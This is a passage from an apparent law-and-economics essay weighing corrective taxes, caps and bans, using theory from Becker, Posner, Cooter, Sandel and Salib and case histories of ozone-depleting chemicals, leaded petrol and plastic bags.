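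Cooter also offered a way to tell whether a law sets a price or a sanction. A price usually depends on the harm and ignores the person's state of mind, so a tax on smoke is the same whether or not the owner intends harm. A sanction usually depends on the state of mind, so the law punishes a deliberate killing more severely than an accidental one, although the harm is the same. On Cooter's account, strict liability is a price and negligence is a sanction. The judgment-proof operator bought safety equipment under the negligence rule but not under strict liability because negligence makes costs jump at the legal standard.

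However, some people treat sanctions as prices anyway. The factory owner might reason that if inspectors catch fewer than one violation in eight, a $10,000 fine costs him less on average than he gains from the extra smoke. Living Economics grants that people may be tempted to discount penalties this way, but holds that most will obey a reasonable standard backed by a reasonable sanction, so choosing the right standard matters more than the size of the penalty. That is plausible for ordinary citizens, but less reassuring when the law has to restrain a handful of companies, each with a great deal to gain and lawyers who can do the same calculation. For these companies, the expected penalty must be well above the gain from breaking the law, or inspectors must be able to stop the activity.

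### Whether an offender's gain counts

Becker subtracts the attacker's $3,000 of satisfaction from the victim's $1,000 of harm, so the assault comes out as an improvement. One could avoid this result by not counting the satisfaction at all. This choice matters for bans in general, because if a user's gain counts for nothing, any harmful activity will fail the comparison and no tax could do better than a ban.

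Whether offenders' gains count can determine whether a higher penalty is worthwhile. Suppose 100 people are tempted by an offence that does $1,000 of harm. It would be worth $500 to 90 of them and $1,500 to the other ten. An average penalty of $1,000 stops the 90. Raising it to $1,600 would also stop the other ten, preventing $10,000 of harm, but would cost $6,000 more in policing. The increase is therefore worth $4,000 if the offenders' gains don't count. If they do, the ten also lose $15,000 of gains, and the result is a net loss of $11,000.

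The argument for counting every offender's gain is that excluding any of them needs a reason, and "it's illegal" is circular when the question is what to make illegal. Some offenders' gains plainly matter. Posner imagines a man lost in the woods who breaks into an empty cabin and takes food to avoid starving. Punishing him severely enough to deter him would be absurd, and he would probably have a defence of necessity. The example is consistent with Posner's view because the absent owner couldn't have sold him the food. That view is in effect a compromise, in which a gain from force can count if the offender had no practical way to buy what he needed, but not if he could have bought it or simply enjoyed the victim's loss.

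Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, doubted both the rule that punishment should equal the damage done and the rule that it should be enough to deter. He showed that each is a special case of a more general rule, that the punishment should equal the net cost of reducing it just enough for one more crime to happen. Suppose that extra crime does $1,000 of harm and costs $200 to prosecute, while the lighter punishment saves $500 across all the other cases. The average penalty should then be $700, or $1,100 if the saving were only $100. So even an economist who considers only harm and cost has no reason to expect the right penalty to equal the harm.

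For most technologies, the dispute over whether to count the user's gain is irrelevant. Much of what a vaccine laboratory or a chemical plant produces goes to patients and customers, and nobody proposes to ignore their gains. Anyone who justified a ban by disregarding the user's gain would also have to explain why the gains to patients and customers should be disregarded.

### Prison when fines are impossible

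Becker thought governments should use fines wherever they could, because fines compensate the public while prison uses up resources. The United States spent about $1 billion on prisons, probation and similar programmes in 1965, not counting prisoners' lost time. But in one study that Becker cites, about half of those convicted of minor offences couldn't pay their fines. He proposed letting people pay in instalments, and using prison only for those who still couldn't cover the harm. Criminal law would then deal with uncompensated harm, and most of its traditional concern with intent and punishment would disappear.

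Posner thought existing law already followed something like this pattern. In his view, criminal penalties mostly deal with people who couldn't pay adequate damages, while lawsuits deter richer people. He considered this efficient and denied that his description was a left-wing complaint about the criminal law. Insurance can't make up the damages that offenders are unable to pay, as it might for accidents, because insurers generally won't cover deliberate wrongdoing.

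Offenders' inability to pay doesn't fully explain why crimes are punished instead of priced. No court would let a billionaire settle an ordinary assault for $10,000, even though he could easily pay. Posner himself gives part of the explanation when he notes that a criminal fine carries a stigma that a damages payment doesn't. That stigma makes the fine look much more like a sanction than a price.

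Harsh penalties also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Posner observes that if the penalty for carelessly injuring someone with a car were death, people would drive too slowly or give up driving, for fear of an accident or a mistaken conviction. Harsh penalties for murder carry little risk of discouraging lawful activity, since few people worry about committing murder by mistake. A severe penalty for using a dangerous technology could frighten people away from useful, lawful work, especially if the law is vague about what it prohibits.

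### How far dangerous technologies resemble crimes

People who compare a dangerous technology to a crime usually mean that its victims never agreed to the risk and that nobody could fully compensate them. Both are true of a laboratory that might start a pandemic. But the laboratory also differs from an attacker in ways that matter to the arguments above.

| | Assault | Drunk driving | A dangerous but useful technology |
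|---|---|---|---|
| Did the victims consent? | No | No | No |
| Can anyone make good the loss? | Often not | Not after a death | Not after a disaster |
| Does the person intend the harm? | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Does every instance do harm? | Yes | No, very few do | No, perhaps none will |
| Do other people benefit? | No | Hardly | Often |
| Could the person have asked everyone at risk? | Yes | No | No |

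The argument about bypassing the market does not apply to harmful technologies, because a developer can't bargain with everyone a technology might harm. Calabresi and Melamed describe a town that wants to turn 1,000 plots of land into a park. Each owner values a plot at $8,000, and the 100,000 citizens would pay $100 each, so the park is worth $10 million and costs $8 million. The sale can still fail, because owners may hold out for a share of the $2 million difference. A billion people with a veto over a technology could block a worthwhile bargain in the same way. Requiring unanimous consent would therefore ban almost everything that puts strangers at risk, including cars.

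Posner goes further and separates invention from theft. A new product can leave many people worse off without their agreement, but it also creates wealth, and the inventor couldn't find and compensate all the losers. This argument is persuasive for a candle-maker who loses customers to the electric light, because somebody else gains what he loses. Deaths in a pandemic don't transfer anything to anyone, so Posner's distinction doesn't excuse them.

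The difficulty of bargaining does not rule out a ban either. Calabresi and Melamed accept criminal sanctions where lawmakers are sufficiently sure who can avoid the harm at the lowest cost, whether or not anyone could have bargained. They also describe a polluter who wants to buy land near many homes. The state could tax the sale by its estimate of the harm to the neighbours. But if the tax would be so high that nobody would pay it, forbidding the sale is cheaper than working out the tax. The state can justify this ban without comparing pollution to crime, as long as it is confident that the harm exceeds any buyer's gain.

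Posner's argument about the price of risk applies to some technologies but not others. Suppose a technology gives each of 8 billion people an extra one in a million chance of death, and each would accept $10 for it. The total is $80 billion, a large but imaginable charge. If the chance of death were one in ten, even $1 million each would come to many times the world's yearly income, and many people would refuse that offer. On this argument, a technology resembles violent crime when it imposes a large risk on each person. The number of people at risk affects the total charge but doesn't make the risk impossible to price.

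### Drunk driving and unlicensed explosives

Endangerment offences, which consist in creating a risk, are a closer comparison than murder for a technology that will probably hurt nobody. For example, the law forbids driving while drunk and keeping explosives without a licence, although most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone and most illegally stored dynamite never goes off. The law also punishes attempts and conspiracies that fail, and Posner explains that doing so makes the completed crime less attractive. Unlike drunk drivers, though, people who attempt a murder want somebody dead.

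Many people could never pay for the harm they might cause, but they can bear the smaller penalty needed if the law punishes the risk itself. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in 50,000 chance of killing someone else on each trip, and preventing a death is worth $10 million. The expected harm is $200 a trip. A fine imposed only after a death would have to be $10 million, which almost no driver could pay. If the police instead catch drunk drivers on one in a hundred trips, whether or not they have hurt anyone, a $20,000 penalty also averages $200 a trip. Some of that penalty can be a lost driving licence or a short time in prison.

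Cooter's rule explains why a government should ban drunk driving rather than sell permits for it at $200 a trip. The harm depends on the road, the hour and the driver, and no official can measure it for each trip, but a police officer can measure the alcohol in a driver's breath. The right conduct is also easy to identify. If a taxi costs $40, hardly any drunk trip is worth $200 more than the alternative, so a ban gives up almost nothing. The ban can also be right even if officials greatly overestimate the danger. The break-even risk for somebody who would save the $40 fare is one in 250,000, so if officials put the danger at one in 50,000 and it is really a quarter of that, they are still right to forbid the trip. The rare driver who is taking a dying friend to hospital can rely on a necessity defence instead of a permit.

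So legislators don't have to show that each use of a technology does harm, or that its users intend harm, before they ban it. But the case against drunk driving is strong because police and doctors have seen many crashes and because drinkers can take a taxi. A new technology may have no accident record, and it may have no substitute either, as when a laboratory offers the only known route to a vaccine. Suppose a technology would be worth $100 billion in total and a disaster would do $100 trillion of harm. The break-even risk of disaster is then one in a thousand. If experts' estimates of the risk run from one in ten thousand to one in ten, the case for a ban depends on which estimate is right, and legislators can't learn that from the law on drunk driving.

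Endangerment offences also tend to be narrower than the bans people use them to defend. The law against drunk driving leaves sober people free to drive. Quarry owners can blast rock if they hold a licence, store the explosives properly and keep records. In both cases the law forbids a dangerous way of doing something but allows a safer one. The natural equivalent for a technology is a licence with conditions, enforced by criminal penalties. Someone who wants to forbid the technology altogether must also show that no safe way of using it exists yet, or that inspectors couldn't tell safe users from dangerous ones.

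## Moral objections to selling permission to harm

A corrective tax lets people keep doing some harm if they pay for it. Many people object to this even when the net value is positive. Some say that victims have rights the state can't sell. Others say that a price removes the blame a ban expresses, or that it lets the rich do what nobody else can afford. These objections rest on different premises, and answering one can strengthen another.

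### Payment without consent

According to the argument from rights, nobody may harm other people without their agreement. Only the person who holds a right can waive it, so a payment to the government can't. When two firms each paid a tax of £50,000 to use a chemical, the people downstream suffered £100,000 of harm and the government got the money. On this view, the firms wronged those people even though they paid the tax.

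The usual reply is to give the revenue to the victims, and it is often enough to compensate them. In that example the revenue equals the harm, and where marginal harm rises, a flat tax raises more than the value of the damage. If marginal harm at *q* tons is £(20 + 3*q*) per ton, a firm that uses 20 tons and is taxed £80 on each pays £1,600 and does £1,000 of harm.

A family that could avoid £1,000 of damage by fitting a £200 water filter won't bother if the government pays for whatever damage it suffers. Paying every household the same fixed sum would preserve the reason to fit the filter, but it would not fully cover the damage to the worst-affected households.

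Compensation also isn't consent. A homeowner forced to sell at the market price gets paid, but she hasn't agreed to give up her house. Nobody can compensate the dead. A charge for a small chance of disaster also doesn't raise enough money to cover the loss. The right charge for a one in a thousand chance of $100 billion of harm is $100 million, which would cover a thousandth of the loss if the disaster happened.

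The argument rules out too much. A safety standard or a cap also leaves some people harmed without their agreement, and unregulated use harms more people and raises no money. Defenders of the argument can limit it to grave harms, or to risks above some level, but then someone has to choose the level. The argument is strongest against selling permission for something that will probably kill or maim a particular person.

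### Paying to litter

At the 1997 Kyoto conference on global warming, the United States wanted any binding emissions limits to include a trading scheme, so that countries could buy and sell the right to pollute. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, attacked the idea in the *New York Times* that December. According to RealClearBooks' *Corruptions of Commodification* (2012), he compared emissions trading to letting people pay to litter. He wanted to strengthen the stigma attached to damaging the planet. He also thought that letting rich countries buy their way out of cutting their own emissions would undermine the sense of common sacrifice that future cooperation would need.

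The objection to selling permission to pollute could be a prediction or a moral judgement. The prediction is that a price removes the stigma that holds people back, so pollution ends up higher than it would otherwise have been. The judgement is that selling a right to pollute is wrong even if pollution falls. Sandel (2013) makes the second kind of argument about other markets. He observes that money can buy a kidney, as the black market shows, and that the real question is whether the law should allow this.

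Sandel's article soon drew criticism from *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997), which defended trading as a responsible way to confront global warming. An article from UC Santa Cruz gives the economists' standard reply that everybody who turns on a light or starts a car already exercises a "right to pollute", and that people exercise it less when they have to pay. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* rejects the claims that pollution is inherently immoral, that money is the wrong measure for the environment, and that selling "environmental indulgencies" unfairly favours the rich.

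The comparison with litter is weaker than it looks because nobody can live without causing some emissions, whereas hardly anybody needs to drop litter, so it makes sense to blame everyone who does. A trading scheme with a cap also still prohibits excess emissions, since a country that emits more than its permits allow has broken the rules. In Cooter's terms, the country faces a price up to the limit and a sanction beyond it. Trade can also reduce emissions more for the same money. If cutting a ton costs $60 at home and $20 abroad, $60 million prevents one million tons at home or three million abroad.

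Cheaper reductions don't resolve Sandel's worry about common sacrifice, though, because that worry is about diplomacy. Poorer countries that had watched richer ones pay instead of changing might later refuse limits of their own, even if every trade had saved money.

A tax can also express disapproval. Legal scholar Peter Salib's *The Pigouvian Constitution* treats stigma, such as the contempt a gun owner faces from his neighbours, as a kind of tax, and a corrective tax as an explicit version of it. Governments could make the message clearer by announcing what the tax is for. This is a fair reply to the prediction, but it won't satisfy someone who holds the moral judgement, because they object to treating blame as one more burden to weigh against the benefits.

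### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence that a price can weaken restraint comes from a study of day-care centres. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how often parents arrived late at ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week, six centres chosen at random charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late, while the other four charged nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without giving a reason.

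| Period | Late pick-ups per centre per week, six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Whole period of the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine ended (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. But the six centres had 202 children between them, so only about one pick-up in ten was late even during the fine.

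There are two main explanations. Gneezy and Rustichini stress that the contract with parents didn't specify the consequences of coming late. Parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place, until they learned from the fine that the worst they faced was 10 shekels. The other explanation, reflected in the paper's title, is that parents had felt they were imposing on a teacher and now felt they were buying extra care. On either account, dropping the fine wouldn't restore the old restraint.

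An economist wouldn't necessarily call the extra lateness a failure. A baby-sitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of care, and parents rarely came more than half an hour after closing time. But the money went to the owner of the centre, while the teachers stayed late twice as often for no extra pay, which is what people who argue from rights object to.

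The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein found the result hard to believe. Econlib quotes his complaint that nobody had checked the accuracy of the research assistants' records and that he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Gneezy and Rustichini responded to such doubts by repeating the experiment at ten centres over 18 weeks (*The Second Day-Care Center Study*, 2005), and they got the managers to agree to take calls from Rubinstein. Late pick-ups rose again under a 10-shekel fine, and this time they rose significantly further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. The replication strengthens the finding, but the same two researchers ran both studies. In online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, people generally say a fine would make them more punctual, but what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did.

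Laboratory experiments suggest that people respond differently to having to pay for harm they cause, so an average can hide the effect. *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) reports an experiment in which people took payment for a task and could then abandon it, leaving extra work for a partner. Having to pay the partner for abandoning the task made no difference on average, but it made considerate people less likely to finish and selfish people more likely to. When the payment went to the experimenter instead, considerate people became more likely to finish.

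That last result is awkward for anyone who wants to answer the argument from rights by paying the victims. The harm looks more like a purchase when the money goes to the person harmed. Sending the money to a third party, such as the government, makes it look more like a penalty, but then the victim gets nothing.

*Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) describes an experiment in which players could take money from a stranger. Some had to pay a fixed fee before taking any, while others paid a fine of the same amount afterwards. The fee significantly reduced the total taken, but the fine didn't, which is surprising if one expects a fee to license bad behaviour more than a fine does. Under both penalties, fewer people took money, but those who did took more. Because the penalties differed only in timing, the experiment doesn't test the effect of the public condemnation that comes with breaking a law.

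Little of this applies directly to a large company facing a large charge. Suppose that guilt deters a parent from being late as much as a charge of 15 shekels would. If a fine removes the guilt, a fine of 10 shekels will deter him less than the guilt did, but a fine of 50 will deter him more. Gneezy and Rustichini thought it likely that no parent would be late if the fine were very large. A corrective tax on a seriously harmful activity is meant to equal the harm, so it would normally deter a company's managers far more than whatever guilt they felt.

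Their explanation about contracts may apply better here. A company that fears closure if it does too much damage might hold back more than one that knows it faces only a £5 million charge. If the charge is well below the harm, replacing a vague threat with a known price could increase the damage. If the government later abolished the charge, the company might not become cautious again.

### What the rich can buy

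According to the fairness objection, a tax favours the rich because how much people will pay depends on how much they have. Suppose a rich man would pay £500 to do something on a whim, and a poor woman who badly needs to do the same thing would pay only £50. A £100 tax stops her but not him. Measured by net value, this is a success. A ban would at least apply to both of them.

Salib accepts that this is a serious problem for the taxes he proposes. He gives $1,000 a year as a reasonable first estimate of the harm from the average gun-owning household. A tax of that size would take 4 per cent of an income of $25,000 and 0.1 per cent of an income of $1 million. His main reply is that nearly every rule has the same effect, and a tax only makes it easier to see. For example, when safety rules close some clinics, patients have to travel further, which is hardest for people with inflexible jobs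 and no help at home.

A government can also return the revenue. Suppose the tax is £50 per use, and a rich person does the taxed activity ten times and a poor person does it twice. The rich person pays £500 and the poor person £100. If the government returns the £600 in equal shares of £300, the rich person is £200 worse off and the poor person £200 better off. Both still pay £50 for each further use, because the refund doesn't depend on how often they do it. Salib gives the same reason for preferring cash to vouchers for the taxed activity.

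The refund addresses who ends up with the money, but not the complaint that rich people can still cause the harm as often as they like. Some people think that certain duties, such as jury service, should fall on everyone in person rather than be replaced by a payment. This is part of Sandel's objection to rich countries paying to avoid cutting their own emissions.

The objection has less force when companies are the ones paying. A small company that can't afford the charge for the harm it does has no obvious claim to cause it for free, since its victims may be poorer than its owners. Fairness may instead require officials to measure the harm properly. If they value damage by what victims would pay to avoid it, a factory in a poor district will face a lower tax than the same factory in a rich one.

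### A dog that frightens people

Some things frighten people just by existing. In 2023 the British government announced that it would ban the American XL bully, a large, muscular dog, after attacks had killed at least five people in two years. Owners would first have to register, neuter, muzzle and insure their dogs. The economist Tyler Cowen defended the ban in a column reprinted in the Taipei Times. He noted, however, that under some economic theories bans should be very rare and a government should charge a high licence fee instead.

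His main argument is that a ban would make people feel safer than a tax that left the dogs rare but legal, because the dogs are symbols of aggression and popular with criminal gangs. People's fear of the dogs is like a fixed harm that comes with any use, however small. Suppose that a tax would reduce the number of dogs to 1,000, and that keeping each one is worth £1,500 a year more to its owner than the expected cost of the injuries it causes, for a total of £1.5 million a year. If a million people each suffer £3 a year of worry as long as any of the dogs might be in the park, the worry costs £3 million a year, so the ban does better by £1.5 million.

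Cowen concedes that the fear may be partly irrational but thinks it still matters, because people feel it every day. This is the weakest point in the argument. Many people fear mobile-phone masts, and a government that banned whatever frightened enough voters would ban a lot of harmless things. Fear is a better reason for a ban when the danger is real and better information wouldn't remove the fear.

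Cowen also applies some of the usual arguments for a ban to the dogs: breaches are easy to spot, officials can't easily tell responsible owners from irresponsible ones, and many other breeds can protect an owner. A further argument is that the dogs had been in Britain only since about 2014, so an early ban would stop more people from developing a taste for them.

In Marginal Revolution's *The British ban on bully dogs*, Cowen adds that liability might work poorly because many owners have little money. He also admits he is suspicious of anyone who wants such a dog, which comes close to giving no weight to what the owners gain.

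The point about timing applies beyond dogs. A ban is less disruptive before many people have bought the thing and built clubs and businesses around it, but that is also when the least is known about the harm. Cowen doesn't treat danger alone as sufficient reason for a ban, and points out that many children die in swimming pools, which remain legal. One difference is that a pool mostly endangers the people who use it, while a dog in a park endangers strangers.

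### The rights of the person who pays

People who do harm have rights as well, and these can be a reason to prefer a tax to a ban. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the American Supreme Court struck down a ban on handguns. Salib (2021) argued that a corrective tax might survive where such a ban had failed, because the constitution protects owning a gun or speaking online but doesn't oblige everyone else to bear the resulting harm.

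Salib says courts ask whether a law aims at a harm the government may legitimately prevent, and whether the burden on the right is proportionate to that harm. Lawyers call the second requirement tailoring, and a ban is poorly tailored. Suppose a gun does $1,000 of expected harm a year. A woman with a violent former husband might value owning one at $5,000, and a man who occasionally shoots at targets might value it at $300. A ban takes the gun from both of them. A $1,000 tax leads the man to give his up and lets the woman keep hers, and the government doesn't have to judge who needs one. Salib would also tax social media companies each time a user shares or likes a fake news story.

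A tax can't help when people disagree about whether something is harmful. Salib's example was abortion, which the Constitution then protected. A legislator who regarded abortion as killing a person would set the tax at about $12 million, the usual estimate of the cost of a lost life, and a court that had struck down a prison sentence for abortion would strike down that tax too. A tax on hateful opinions would fail for the same reason.

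Two Supreme Court decisions in 2022 changed the law he was describing. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the constitutional right to abortion. *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* required courts to judge gun laws by whether they fit the country's historical tradition of firearm regulation, rather than by weighing burdens against benefits. That removes much of the support for a gun tax, though the reasoning could still apply to other rights.

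The obvious objection is that a legislature could disguise a ban as a tax by setting the rate so high that nobody pays. The Supreme Court warned in 1819 that the power to tax involves the power to destroy. Salib replies that officials find it harder than one might expect to falsify estimates of harm. He reports that when the first Trump administration tried to justify repealing environmental rules, it could often change the figures only slightly, and when it made figures up, the fabrication was obvious. Courts could therefore review the estimates, which would be better than the hunches judges use now. He also suggests guaranteeing that everyone can exercise each right to some minimum extent, whatever the tax.

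An honest tax on a very harmful activity may stop it completely, so a high rate doesn't by itself prove bad faith. The tax is a disguised ban only if the rate exceeds any reasonable estimate of the harm. With guns, a court can compare the rate with records of many thousands of shootings. With a disaster that has never happened, honest experts' estimates may differ by a factor of 100. A legislature that wanted a ban could adopt the highest estimate, and a judge would have little basis for calling it unreasonable.

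## Technologies that governments taxed, capped or banned

Governments have chosen between taxes, caps and bans for many technologies, and some of those choices are documented well enough to compare with the theory. Ozone-depleting chemicals, leaded petrol, plastic bags and biological weapons are useful cases because they differ in how the harm grows with use, what people could use instead, and how cheating could be detected.

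### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, cleaned electronic parts and put the bubbles in foam. They drift up through the air and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and cataracts. A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, and Fleischer thought corrective taxes worked best for that kind of pollution.

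The damage from CFCs depends on how much has built up in the air. CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, stays there for about 50 years, and 2 per cent of it disappears each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). If the world emits 5 units a year, the stock grows until it reaches 250 units, when the 2 per cent lost each year equals the 5 units added. Halving emissions would halve the eventual stock to 125 units, and only stopping them would let it keep falling towards zero. One year's emissions add little to the stock, so marginal harm hardly rises within a year, which favours a flat tax over a cap under Weitzman's formula.

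Governments capped CFC production before they banned it. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to freeze production and then halve it. In August 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules to halve production and imports through tradable allowances, and in 1989 Congress added a tax, according to the agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*. Meanwhile, a scientific panel had found ozone loss over the middle latitudes as well as the poles. According to an account from the Clinton White House, this prompted governments to reconsider, and in London in 1990 they agreed to end production altogether. Industrialised countries stopped making most CFCs by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

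A cap on CFC production lets some people profit by making CFCs scarce. Palmer and Quinn (1981), in *Economic Impact Assessment of a Chlorofluorocarbon Production Cap*, estimated that capping American production at its 1980 level would cost the economy $275 million to $342 million over the decade, depending on how quickly users adapted. They also expected the cap to move wealth away from the industries that used CFCs and their customers.

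The tax gave the government some of the extra profit that the cap created for makers. Suppose a chemical costs $1 a pound to make, and the cap leaves so little of it that buyers will pay $4. Without a tax, the makers keep the extra $3. A tax of $2 takes most of it without changing the price or the amount sold. A tax of $5 raises the price to $6, so buyers take less than the cap allows, and the tax limits use instead of the cap.

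The US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals started at $1.37 a pound in 1990, about twice the price of the product, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout*. Congress multiplied this rate by a factor for how much ozone each chemical destroys, so the tax roughly followed the harm. By 1995 the rate was $5.35. Boroshok reports in *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994–1995* that the amount of taxed chemicals sold or used fell from 375 million pounds in 1993 to 135 million pounds in 1995. Revenue fell by about a third over those two years, even though the rate rose by $2.

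Economists disagree about how much of that fall the tax caused. Hoerner says it helped cut production well below the Protocol's limits, while others doubt that it changed business decisions at all. The sales figures can't settle the question, because the production limits were tightening at the same time and firms knew that a ban would start in January 1996.

Substitutes for CFCs were cheap only in new equipment. Converting a car's air conditioner cost about $250, and by the end of 1995 owners had converted only 5,000 of about 90 million cars with CFC systems. Converting all of them would have cost more than $20 billion. The ban avoided most of this expense because it covered only production and imports, so people could keep using existing stocks and recycled CFCs. Companies stockpiled between 90 million and 150 million lb. The tax still applied to these stocks, so it discouraged people from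 using them even though the ban allowed it.

The exemptions also helped smugglers. Pasfield and Paeffgen, in *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax* (2013), explain that developing countries could legally make CFCs for ten years longer, and that the American tax made smuggling them even more profitable. The EPA knew which companies held allowances but not who was importing, and the customs officers who did know had not heard of the phase-out. In the mid-1990s, ozone-depleting chemicals were second only to cocaine among goods smuggled through the port of Miami. Customs began to notice the problem after an inspector there had her car's air conditioning replaced, learned about the rules, and was alarmed at how much was coming through her port.

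Once officials were looking for smuggled chemicals, smugglers labelled newly made chemicals as recycled. In 1997 nearly all American imports of Halon 1301, a fire-fighting chemical, from China carried that label, although China's only plant for recycling it couldn't have produced so much. An inspector couldn't tell an illegal cylinder from a legal one without investigating in the exporting country. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that a ban is easier to enforce than a tax, but they assume that anyone can see a breach.

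Atmospheric measurements later revealed a different breach. CFC-11 concentrations had been falling as expected, but Rigby's *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* describes how American government measurements showed the decline slowing from 2013. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 per cent, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so someone was probably making CFC-11 secretly. Changes in the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise.

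Experts disagreed about how much the extra emissions mattered. The industry body EFCTC said they added about 1 per cent to the chlorine in the stratosphere and wouldn't significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery. An atmospheric scientist told the Associated Press that the recovery would be in danger if the "rogue production" continued. The Protocol has still been a success. All 197 countries have joined, and the ozone layer is projected to return to its 1980 level by 2040, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *What Fixing the Ozone Layer Can Teach Us About Carbon Import Fees* (2024).

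### Leaded petrol

From the 1920s, American refiners added lead to petrol because it was the cheapest way to stop engines from knocking. Lead from exhausts damages children's intelligence and raises adults' blood pressure, and even small amounts do harm. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports EPA estimates that cutting lead from 0.1 grams a gallon to nothing in 1988 would have cost refiners $149 million and brought benefits of $193 million to $635 million.

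The US government's first rules on leaded petrol, in 1974, were meant to protect the catalytic converters in new cars. Lead destroys the converters, so stations had to sell unleaded petrol for these cars. The EPA began limiting the average lead content of each refinery's petrol in 1979. In 1982 it set a limit of 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol, which it cut to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986. The ban followed in 1996. Refiners could replace lead with other additives or by processing the fuel differently, and the EPA thought unleaded petrol cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to make than leaded.

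Cutting lead from gasoline cost some refineries much more than others, so from 1982 the EPA let refineries that used less lead than the limit allowed sell the difference to refineries that used more. As a result, more of the reduction happened at the refineries where it cost least.

The share of lead covered by traded rights grew from about 7 per cent in 1983 to more than half in 1987. In 1985 refiners could also save unused rights for later, and they banked 10.6 billion grams before the limits tightened. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars, including more than $225 million from banking. The figure for trading is rough, because the EPA kept no full record of prices.

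Limits on lead in petrol reduced lead less than the replacement of old cars did. Between 1979 and 1988 the limits accounted for about 36 per cent of the fall in lead from petrol, or more than half a million tons. They were still well worth their cost. The EPA predicted that they would bring $7.8 billion in benefits in 1986 and cost $608 million. Three-quarters of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, but the rest would have been about three times the costs.

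Enforcement was harder than the EPA expected. The EPA limited the lead in each gallon rather than the total amount, so it had to check both how much lead refiners used and how many gallons they produced. It compared refiners' reports with the sales figures of lead additive makers, which worked well for checking lead but less well for checking gallons.

Service stations could earn lead rights by adding alcohol to petrol. If a station mixed 10 gallons of alcohol with 90 gallons of petrol containing 99 grams of lead, the limit of 1.1 grams a gallon allowed 110 grams in the mixture. The station could sell the right to use the other 11 grams, although it had removed no lead. This did no harm if the alcohol replaced 10 gallons of leaded petrol that drivers would otherwise have bought, and Newell and Rogers regard blending as a cheap way to comply. But about 600 blenders were soon sending the EPA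 reports full of errors. Other firms claimed rights for petrol they had never made, and false rights could change hands several times before anyone noticed. The EPA began auditing suspect refineries, and in 1987 it issued 17 notices of violation with proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

Trading also changed the politics. The Reagan administration had promised to give business relief from regulation and considered loosening the lead limits. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the policy, argues that the savings from trading mattered more for winning agreement to stricter limits than for efficiency. Large refiners that had already invested in making unleaded petrol wanted to keep the rules, and small refiners that couldn't afford the equipment could buy rights from them.

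The EPA's own figures justified a complete ban on lead in motor petrol by 1988, but the agency waited because some older engines needed a little lead to protect their valves. When the ban took effect in 1996, almost no lead remained in the petrol, so the ban cost almost nothing. It also simplified enforcement, because any lead additive was now a violation.

### Plastic bags

The harm from a plastic bag depends on where it ends up. A bag that blows into the sea can entangle an animal or block its gut, while another may go safely to a landfill. Shops cannot tell in advance which bags will cause harm, so a charge per bag can reflect only the average harm. Breaches of bag rules are easy to see, because every customer knows whether the shop gave out a bag. Papp and Oremus (2025), in *Plastic bag bans and fees reduce harmful bag litter on shorelines*, count more than 100 countries with rules on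 bags.

Papp and Oremus used records from 45,067 American shoreline clean-ups, in which volunteers logged what they picked up, to compare places that had adopted a bag policy with places that hadn't. According to CBS News' *Do plastic bag bans and fees work?*, the study covered 2017 to 2023 and more than 600 bag policies. The policies reduced bags' share of the litter by 25 to 47 per cent, so if bags would otherwise have made up 10 per cent of the items, they made up 5.3 to 7.5 per cent. The effect grew over time. These figures don't show how many fewer bags reached the shore, because a share can also fall when other litter increases.

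Fees on plastic bags appeared to reduce litter most, though the evidence on fees is tentative, and bans that exempted thicker bags appeared to reduce it least. In Newser's *Areas With Plastic Bag Rules Have Cleaner Beaches*, Oremus suggests that fees may do better because some places spend the revenue on removing litter, as Washington, DC, does along its rivers. If so, fees work partly by paying for clean-up, and a city with a ban could get the same benefit by funding clean-up from other taxes.

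In 2015 Chicago banned plastic bags less than 2.25 thousandths of an inch thick. Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2022) found that shops got around the ban by giving away thicker ones. In 2017 the city replaced the ban with a tax of 7 cents on every disposable bag, paper or plastic, and both bag use and overall environmental harm fell sharply. The tax didn't backfire as the Haifa day-care fine had, perhaps because few shoppers had felt guilty about taking a free bag.

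This is weaker evidence for taxes over bans than it looks, because the tax covered every disposable bag and the ban covered only thin plastic ones. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers observe that no government had yet considered banning all disposable shopping bags. A 7-cent tax on thin plastic bags alone would presumably also have led shops to switch to thicker ones.

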